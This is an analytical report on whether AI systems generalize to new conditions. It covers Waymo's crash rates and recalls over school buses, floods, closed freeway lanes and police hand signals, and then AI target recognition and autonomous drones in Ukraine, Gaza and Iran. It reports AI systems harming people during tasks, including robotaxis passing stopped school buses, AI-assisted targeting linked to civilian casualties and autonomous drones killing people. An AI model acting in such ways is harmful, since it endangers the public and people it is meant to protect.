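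The only total Tesla has released is from July 2026, when its head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Federal crash reports have no "notable" category. Even if the phrase meant that no crash was serious enough to report to the police, human drivers who crash at the rate in the institute's study would have a 21% chance of driving that far without such a crash, and a 57% chance of doing so without an injury crash. The total is encouraging for Tesla but far too small to show that its cars are safer than human drivers.

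*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the record has since got worse, with robotaxi crashes in the federal reports rising faster than miles driven. It makes the same argument about the driver-assistance system in customers' cars, and notes that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of that system's miles in about a year. City streets are harder to drive, so this shift could raise the crash rate even if the software hadn't changed.

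Baidu's robotaxis operate mainly in China, so the American federal data don't show how they perform.

Jang compared the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers'. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two were equally common. The rear-end result was similar without Waymo, though much less certain. This method can't show how often driverless cars crash, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo but ten times as many.

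### Whether performance held as the service grew

Waymo drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. Its rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles between those years, according to Teoh and colleagues. The fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the larger service was less safe.

Waymo's later totals look equally steady, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark at 171, 221 and 271 million miles. But each total includes all the earlier miles, so a recent decline in safety could go unnoticed. Subtracting the figures through March 2026 from those through June isolates the latest three months, when the cars drove about 51 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes. That is 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 over all the earlier miles. Companies sometimes revise their reports, so the exact rate may change,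 but a serious decline in safety would probably have shown up.

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its cars can handle new streets of familiar kinds. But the totals combine many versions of the software, and Waymo says it uses its safety case, not these figures, to decide whether a new version is ready.

The best evidence about new places comes from Atlanta, the latest city in the comparison. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles there with about 7 injury crashes, or 0.81 per million miles. Even the top of the 95% interval (about 0.3 to 1.7) is far below the human benchmark of 6.44. There were no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so this could easily be luck.

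Across the five cities, Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's percentage reduction therefore differs between cities mainly because human crash rates differ. Its cars perform similarly in all five, as one would expect if their driving generalizes to new cities.

But none of these cities gets much snow, and Waymo hasn't published crash rates for the other ten metropolitan areas where it runs driverless rides. The company also argues that its crash rates could not be so low unless its cars could handle many of the difficult situations people face. This argument is convincing for situations that are common at this scale, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but much less convincing for rare situations or for mistakes that seldom injure anyone.

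## Where driverless cars have failed in uncommon situations

Some of Waymo's mistakes have barely affected its crash rate but have still led to recalls. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall report with NHTSA. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars. Waymo writes its own recall reports, so they give the company's view of what went wrong, but they are more exact about dates and causes than most news coverage.

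### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation that October, the car passed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, then continued down the road past the stop arm.

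Waymo traced this behaviour to a software update dated August 20, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the path.

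The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring detected this, and the company now considers it the first known case. In October, its engineers looked into a rise in such events and found the cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and between November 5 and 17 Waymo sent the fix to all 3,067 affected cars. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

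Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for illegal passing between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions resulting from it. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true rate of illegal passing was higher, since the first known case did not lead to a citation.

The fix didn't end the problem. The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that five incidents happened after Waymo assured it of a fix, according to The Robot Report. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because the rollout took until November 17. But by late January 2026 the district had counted 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall.

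On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. The query covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

The fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that it was useless, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six, most would fall after the fix even though the monthly number had halved. But the later incidents do suggest that the August update was not the only cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation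 Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one of them. On January 12, 2026, a car in Austin stopped correctly for the bus and drove on only after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers don't set a high standard for comparison.

Waymo replies that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. If that is complete, it is good news, because the fleet drove about 51 million miles from April to June and would have received about 40 citations at the previous autumn's rate. However, the months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or an officer to catch the violation. Our best guess is that the November 2025 fix removed one cause, that other causes remained, and that later changes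 dealt with at least some of them.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were being picked up and dropped off. In December 2025, Waymo said its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It did later restrict where its cars go in response to problems with floods and freeways.

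### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads when a lane may be impassable.

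The car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. This may be because the depth of water is hard to judge from the surface. A car that stopped in a fast lane for every large puddle would risk being hit from behind, and rear-end crashes are already the most common kind of injury crash for Waymo's cars. Slowing down is a sensible compromise in shallow water, but in deep water the car can still lose control.

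Waymo restricted its service the same day. It changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall, filed in May, covered 3,791 cars. Waymo was still working on a final remedy at the time, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing it.

This kind of restriction can prevent accidents immediately, but it doesn't make the cars any better at judging water. It also works only where somebody expects a flood, so it would do little to help a car that meets water from a burst main on a dry day.

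### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to fix its problem with closed freeway lanes. The dates of the spring incidents come from its amended recall filing of July 2, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The dates of the autumn incidents come from a later filing, summarized in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars entering a closure | What Waymo did next |
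|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | – |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracks and responds to closures |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software |
| October 1 to November 6 | – | 8 | Updated the software again |
| November 9 | Highway 101, south of San Francisco | 3 | Left freeways nationwide after California's ban, and recalled 4,488 cars |

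In Phoenix, Waymo's cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The closures had been planned in advance, so the cars could in principle have known about them without reading the signs. That is presumably why Waymo first responded by improving its information about closures.

The Bay Area cars drove between the cones that marked a lane as closed. Waymo told NHTSA that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognize the construction zone. This leaves unclear whether the cars missed the cones or saw them and drove between them to avoid something else, and these faults need different repairs. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said it "started freaking out" near where all the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

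The June update addressed both possibilities. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be in one. It also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a closure. Waymo began the update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25, and had the new software on every car capable of driverless operation by June 29.

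The autumn incidents in the later filing began on October 1, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. On November 6, Waymo released another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

California's restriction took effect on November 11. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the May 18 incidents. A week later, Waymo also took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country, and on November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Waymo is still working on a final remedy.

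At least 15 of the 24 incidents in the table happened on three days. Several cars probably reached the same closure and made the same mistake because they were running the same software. The rule of three doesn't allow for this kind of fleet-wide failure. The 24 incidents may therefore come from far fewer distinct weaknesses, and one confusing set of cones can send several robotaxis toward the same road crew.

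Waymo says that none of the autumn entries led to a collision or injury. That is some evidence that the cars still avoid people and machines when they drive where they shouldn't. But there were only 11 entries. Even if they were independent, having no collisions would be compatible with a collision in up to 24% of entries (at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/11)). Road workers also expect a closed lane to be empty and may step into it without looking.

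### Police directing traffic

The day after the three cars entered the closure on Highway 101, another Waymo car encountered a traffic break, in which a police car weaves slowly across all lanes of a freeway with its lights on so that nobody can pass and the road ahead clears. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California also cited this incident when it imposed the restriction.

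In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan describes his first traffic break after moving to California, when a police car swerved across the road with its lights flashing. He did not know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the car because the officer obviously did not want anyone to overtake. He argues that driving is partly a social activity, and that the hard cases for robotaxis arise when people replace the usual rules with improvised ones.

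Traffic breaks are routine in California, and Waymo had tested on the state's freeways for years, so its engineers could have foreseen this situation and may well have prepared for it. The car lacked either practice with this maneuver or the general understanding that let Hogan handle it without practice.

The other recall of November 19 concerns police officers directing traffic by hand at junctions. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. It seems that the car recognized the signal but did not keep following it once the officer was out of view. A human driver would normally remember being told to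 wait.

Waymo finished updating its cars for this on November 6, before it filed the recall. A month is too short to tell whether the update works, especially since few junctions have an officer directing traffic on any given day. Related problems will need separate answers. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed to drive.

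### The child struck in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to Waymo. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby.

Waymo said soon afterwards that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably prevented a worse injury.

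But the comparison takes 17 miles per hour as given, and NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough in the first place. With equally hard braking from the same point, a car travelling at less than about 16 miles per hour (√(17² − 6²)) would have stopped before reaching the child. A careful parent who saw the crossing guard and the double-parked cars might have been driving at 10. Waymo's claim is about reactions, so it could be correct even if the car should have been going more slowly.

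NHTSA is also examining whether the car kept to the posted speed limits and what it did after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own investigation. Until they report, this crash is weak evidence for or against generalization. Children running out from behind parked cars are a familiar hazard, and Waymo has a good record with pedestrians. It is still unclear whether its software slows the car for a school at drop-off time before any child appears.

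### Sorting the failures by cause

In some of these cases the car failed to recognize what was in front of it, and in others it recognized the situation but gave more weight to another aim. A simplified planner shows the difference. Suppose a car stops whenever

p · H > C

where p is its estimate of the chance that going on is dangerous or forbidden, H is the harm if it is, and C is the cost of stopping. If H is 100 and C is 5, the car stops once p is above 5%. A car that fails to make sense of a row of cones might put p at 2% and drive on. That is a failure of recognition, and training on more closures could cure it. Now suppose that the car is certain about the cones, so that p is 100%, but wrongly calculates that stopping would block an emergency vehicle, which raises C to 120. It will drive on anyway, and no improvement in recognizing cones will help.

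Waymo's planning software is largely learned and won't contain a formula this tidy. The distinction still fits its filings fairly well:

| Failure | Apparent cause | Remedy and result so far |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Recognized, but outweighed by the aim of not blocking the bus; introduced by an update | Fixed in November 2025, but cars passed more buses afterwards; no citations since March, according to Waymo |
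| Flooded road, April 2026 | Recognized as possibly impassable, but the car only slowed | Cars stay away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Not recognized | Better information about closures; entries elsewhere followed |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Not recognized, outweighed by avoiding other hazards, or both | Software update in June; new entries in the autumn |
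| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Not settled | Software update on November 6, then no freeway driving |
| Police hand signals | Recognized, but apparently not remembered | Software update finished on November 6; too early to judge |

Only the school bus filing attributes the problem to a particular update. The flood and construction recalls cover software going back to March 2022, which suggests those weaknesses existed long before the cars met the conditions that exposed them.

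The original school bus fault looks like an ordinary software fault. Stopped school buses are common on American streets, and the previous release did not have this problem. Predicting what a bus will do and keeping out of its way were each reasonable functions, but they interacted badly after one of them changed. Any complex program can develop such a fault, with or without machine learning. It does resemble the underspecification that D'Amour's team described, since the new release presumably passed Waymo's tests. The fault is a reason to test every release on school buses, but it is weak evidence of whether the cars can handle unfamiliar roads.

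The hand-signal fault may be of the same kind. If the software drops an instruction when it can no longer detect the person who gave it, it will do so at a familiar junction in Phoenix as well as at a new one.

Closed lanes are the best candidate for a real failure of generalization. Cones and signs are familiar objects, but road crews arrange them differently every night, around different ramps and merges. Waymo had 13 entries into closed lanes to learn from in the spring, and it improved the software's recognition and priorities. In autumn, the software still failed at other closures. We would expect this pattern from a system that learns the cases it is shown but not the general concept of a closure.

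Another possible explanation is that the June repair was incomplete, for instance because it still gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo could test this by replaying the spring closures in simulation with the software its cars were running in October. If the cars still failed at those closures, the repair would be at fault, but if they failed only at the new ones, the problem would be generalization. The answer affects how soon the cars should return to freeways, because a faulty repair can be corrected and checked against a known list of closures, whereas a failure to generalize would call for tests on many closures that the engineers had not used in training.

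The flooded road falls somewhere between the two. Slowing down is a poor response to water the car may not be able to cross, but engineers can change that response in a day. Choosing a better one is harder because the car has to tell a puddle from a flood on roads where it may never have seen either. Waymo first dealt with the problem by keeping its cars away.

An experienced driver deals with roadworks, heavy rain, school buses and police officers every year, though human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Each of these situations is rare enough per mile for a fault to persist through millions of miles of driving, but common enough for a fleet of several thousand cars to meet it again within weeks of a failed repair.

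## How AI performs in drones and target recognition on the battlefield

Soldiers hide from drones and try to deceive them, unlike the road crews that driverless cars encounter. How badly this affects a drone's software depends on the task. Following a vehicle that a pilot has picked out takes much less generalization than finding and classifying vehicles. Deciding whether a strike is lawful and wise is harder still, since it depends on what people intend and who else is nearby. The best results from Ukraine are for following a chosen target, so they are weak evidence of how well AI performs the harder tasks.

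### Following a chosen target

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves small first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers the drone through live video from its camera, often until it crashes into its target. Ukrainian operators told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that small, cheap drones usually succeed in only 10% to 15% of missions. The institute's March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, puts the rate at only 30% to 50% even for highly skilled pilots. Missions can fail because jamming or a hill cuts the radio link, the video lags by two or three seconds, or the target moves.

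Terminal guidance helps with all of these problems because the software takes over once the pilot has selected a target on the screen. CSIS reports that this guidance raised the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

These percentages come from interviews, not a trial or flight records. Several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them, which is somewhat reassuring, but companies that sell guidance systems have an interest in high numbers. The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. A rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is a factor of 3.5 to 8. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, describes a rise from 30–50% to around 80%, a factor of only 1.6 to 2.7. His starting point matches CSIS's figure for skilled pilots, so guidance may help average pilots much more than good ones.

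It is also unclear which flights the interviewees counted. Suppose half of all drones get close enough for the pilot to select a target, and guidance then succeeds 75% of the time. Only 37.5% of the drones launched would hit something. If pilots without guidance succeed in 15% of all launches, guidance improves the success rate by a factor of 2.5, but comparing 75% with 15% would suggest a factor of 5.

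"Success" is also loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point. A hit rate doesn't show whether the pilot had picked a real tank or a decoy. Few units had the technology at the time. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If the best units got them first, some of the improvement may be due to the units rather than the AI.

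Even so, a large improvement is plausible, because guidance takes over where the radio link is most likely to fail. But such an improvement wouldn't show that the software generalizes well. Some basic guidance systems track the contrast between a target and its background and need no training, as Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri. More advanced systems have learned to recognize types of object, which helps them keep tracking a target that is partly hidden. With both kinds of system, a person has already done the hardest part, which is recognizing the tank.

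Guidance can still fail if its makers haven't prepared it for real conditions. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that large numbers of poorly trained build-your-own drone kits reached the front in 2024 and quickly failed.

### Finding and classifying targets

Target recognition software usually gives each answer a confidence score. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are correct. But scores that are well calibrated on familiar images can be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones.

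In December 2021, the news site Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental US Air Force system for finding missiles. Engineers had trained it on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it images from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. The system was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%.

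Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for analysing drone and satellite images with AI. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

Journalists reported both sets of figures without the test images or sample sizes that other researchers would need to check them. The figures also describe older systems. They show how much accuracy can drop in unfamiliar conditions, but they are poor estimates of how accurate military systems are now.

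Armies have published few comparable measurements since. CSIS reports that Ukrainian software can recognize targets from up to 2 kilometres away in the best conditions, but from an average of only 1 kilometre in combat. Even 1 kilometre is a large improvement on the earlier range of 300 metres, but CSIS doesn't report how often the software is wrong at either distance.

More recent evidence consists mostly of testimony, and it conflicts. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from April 2026. The developers had trained the AI on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, so unfamiliar targets don't fully explain the misses. By contrast, Merlin Hipp, founder of the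 German company Lancelot Systems, said that his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty and that its next version would match the very best pilots.

Hipp's figure seems to be the model's confidence, not its accuracy. In his demonstration, the software displayed a percentage above each vehicle, up to 90% for some in the foreground and lower for those farther away. The Air Force system's confidence was also about 90%. To measure accuracy, his company would need to test the model on labelled images that weren't used in training, and report separate results for snow, smoke, distance and camouflage.

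Two cases from the war in Ukraine show that image recognition can become less useful when the setting changes. Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on data from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East. When analysts tried to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine with it in 2022, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to its training data, according to ARI. In the same year, a Ukrainian team called Avengers trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads used by Russian columns. After Russia retreated from northern Ukraine, the cameras had much less traffic to film, and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

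The Avengers team responded partly by narrowing the task. CSIS reports that small models, each trained for a particular kind of drone footage or for satellite images, were much more accurate than a single model for everything. Driverless car companies similarly narrow the task by operating only in certain places.

The rapid progress of large AI models doesn't transfer directly to small drones. A drone in a heavily jammed area can't rely on a connection to a data centre, so developers have to compress its model to run on board. A more capable model needs more computing power, which adds weight and cost to a machine that may fly only once. An analyst at headquarters can use a much better model than the one inside a cheap drone.

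Accuracy also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose software detects 80% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones:

| Area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 50 | 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 94% |
| Town | 5 | 500 | 4 | 25 | 14% |

The software is equally good at recognizing each type of vehicle in both places. But in the town, about six out of seven alarms are false because there are so many more civilian vehicles. A drone that attacks whatever raises an alarm would be far more dangerous to civilians there, even if a test at the front had gone well.

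### Judging whether to strike

Recognizing a tank is only part of deciding whether to attack it. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Its proportionality rule forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as verifying a target and calling off an attack if circumstances change. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that applying these rules takes human judgment as well as fast data processing.

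Better object recognition would help forces distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, but it wouldn't be enough. CSIS describes software that can identify infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, among other things. But a civilian car may be carrying soldiers to the front, and a truck may be carrying bread to a village, so classifying both vehicles correctly wouldn't establish whether an attack is lawful.

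Surrender is harder because a person's legal status can change in seconds. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers may not attack people who clearly express an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they don't commit a hostile act or try to escape. A drone that applied this rule would have to interpret raised hands or a dropped rifle, sometimes in grainy video, and detect if the soldier picked the rifle up again. A badly wounded soldier lying still may look much like an unhurt one taking cover.

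Training a system to recognize surrender would be difficult because recordings of surrender are much rarer than recordings of vehicles, and people surrender in many different ways. There seem to be no public figures on how accurately any deployed weapon recognizes surrender or injury. But soldiers do face drones with no enemy soldier in sight. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who said he saw only drones until he surrendered.

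Whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on facts that no camera can show, such as who is inside a building or how much a bridge matters to next week's operation. AI can help people gather these facts from reports. Someone still has to judge how many civilian deaths a military gain could justify, and there is no set of correct answers to train or test a system on.

### AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

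In Gaza and Iran, armies have reportedly used AI mainly to help people choose targets for other weapons. This gives people a chance to catch mistakes, but only if they have enough time and information.

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rates how likely individuals in Gaza are to belong to an armed group. According to reports that Kirichenko cites, it identified up to 37,000 potential targets linked to Hamas, which sped up air strikes and contributed to significant civilian casualties. The magazine +972 first described the system in April 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender was about 90% accurate in a sample check, and that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence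 and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If 10% of the names on a list of 37,000 people were wrong, 3,700 people would be listed by mistake. Careful checks could remove many of them, but spending 20 minutes on each person would take more than 12,000 hours, compared with about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. Checking every name properly would therefore use up much of the time that AI saves in drawing up the list.

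Less is known about the 2026 war with Iran. ARI cites reports that American forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, and that automated targeting let them strike at a pace people alone could not have sustained. It also says the operations produced documented targeting errors. In March 2026, a group of US senators asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties.

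ARI doesn't show that AI caused any particular error. Outdated intelligence or a human mistake could also put a school on a target list. Investigators would need to know what the system recommended, what information it used and what the analysts did with the recommendation. According to ARI, it is unclear whether analysts could really assess the recommendations and intervene. People tend to trust automated advice too readily, especially under time pressure, so formal human approval is weak evidence of a careful check.

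### Reported killings by autonomous drones

Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe drones that killed people after choosing their own targets, one in a Ukrainian test in about 2024 and the other in a Russian attack in July 2026. The two incidents are easy to confuse because articles about both appeared in August.

The account of the Ukrainian test comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker quoted in *New Scientist* on June 10. He said a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found, without any link to an operator. The unit then sent piloted drones to check the results, which included "a couple of soldiers and one truck", according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*.

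Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test, and Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine has not officially confirmed it. Even if his account is accurate, it reveals little about how well the drones chose their targets. He didn't say how many of the ten missed or what else was in the area. The drones were also set to attack anything they found, so they didn't have to tell a soldier from a civilian or an enemy truck from a friendly one. He said the technology was never used more widely.

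Officially, Ukraine does not use weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its rules ban fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Ukraine has also tested a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the drone had taken part in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. It is unclear whether those strikes fit the official policy, because a ban on targeting people might still allow a drone to choose among targets such as vehicles or radars.

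The Russian attack is better documented. On July 6, a small drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that its operators had programmed it to fly to the station and that it then selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times).

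Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the one in the fatal drone held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

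Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other drones were its product, but this doesn't show what the software did. The Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, the lack of antennas and radio signals is good evidence that nobody was steering. Similarly, Ukrainian analysts found that Russia's V2U drones lack the parts an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

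People chose the petrol station, and the software chose which propane tank to hit, so whether the drone was "fully autonomous" depends on which of the two counts as the target. The Pentagon's definitions are similarly unclear about drones sent to attack a formation of tanks. The Ukrainian test is a clearer case of autonomy, because people had chosen only an area.

The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). It apparently failed at navigation, and its software may have recognized the tanks correctly. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone had been trained in virtual reality. That might help explain why it handled a real street badly, though nobody has published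 enough about the training to tell. Better software would not have made the attack lawful or humane, because people had sent the drone to blow up propane tanks at a civilian petrol station.

### Enemy adaptation and retraining

Enemy countermeasures can make a weapon far less accurate. Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur artillery shells, which find their targets by satellite navigation, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. These shells don't use AI to recognize targets, and a drone that navigates by camera wouldn't have the same weakness. But armies can adapt to cameras too. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia changed how its parked aircraft looked, apparently to confuse recognition software, the analyst Kateryna Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press.

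Developers respond by collecting new images, labelling them and retraining the model. A simple calculation shows how much their speed matters. Suppose a model has accuracy a when it is up to date and b after the enemy adapts. The enemy adapts every T days, and the developers need R days to catch up. If R is no longer than T, then:

Average accuracy = a − (a − b) · R/T

With invented values of 80% for a, 30% for b and 7 days for R, the results are:

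| Enemy adapts every | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60 days | 74% |
| 30 days | 68% |
| 14 days | 55% |
| 7 days | 30% |

In the last row, each update arrives just as the enemy changes again, so the model is always out of date. A test of the newly updated model would show 80% accuracy in every row. To predict performance in the field, an army therefore also needs to know how fast its opponent adapts.

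Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognizes drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for retraining, and then updates all the stations remotely, CSIS reports. Listening stations are an easy case for retraining because they survive to record the next drone, and the team can use the sound of every drone that flies past.

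Ukraine has a great deal of data for retraining. The non-profit OCHI has gathered 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews since 2022, according to Kirichenko. The Avengers team labels images to a common standard and keeps a separate test set that includes vehicles in different colours, under nets and hidden in bushes. Drone makers can request footage that matches their own cameras and flying heights, and train their models without taking the sensitive data away. These resources speed up retraining and let developers test their models more reliably than they could with ordinary footage.

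But even this much footage has gaps. If a vehicle is hidden so well that nobody spots it, nobody labels it, and the next model can't learn from it. Sorting and labelling images is also slow and expensive. And because of the underspecification that D'Amour's team found, a retrained model may do worse in some old conditions while improving in new ones.

Removing the operator can slow this process. A piloted drone sends back video that shows what it missed. The drones in the 2024 test sent nothing, so the unit had to fly other drones over the area afterwards. If an autonomous drone destroys itself attacking a decoy, its developers may never learn about the mistake or its cause, so they may be unable to use it to retrain the system.

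These lessons all come from the war in Ukraine. Kostiuk and colleagues warn NATO that future conflicts are unlikely to have the same geography, climate or countermeasures. An ally could adopt Ukraine's retraining methods, but Ukraine's models might be much less useful in a desert or at sea.

### The argument over letting drones choose

Autonomy is useful to militaries because a drone that can find its own target can continue its mission when its radio link to the pilot is jammed. It can also protect soldiers. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov said Ukraine wants to move drone operators away from the front because a Russian unit called Rubicon hunts them. One person could also direct several drones at once, which would help an army that is short of soldiers. Software can also react faster than people, especially against incoming drones.

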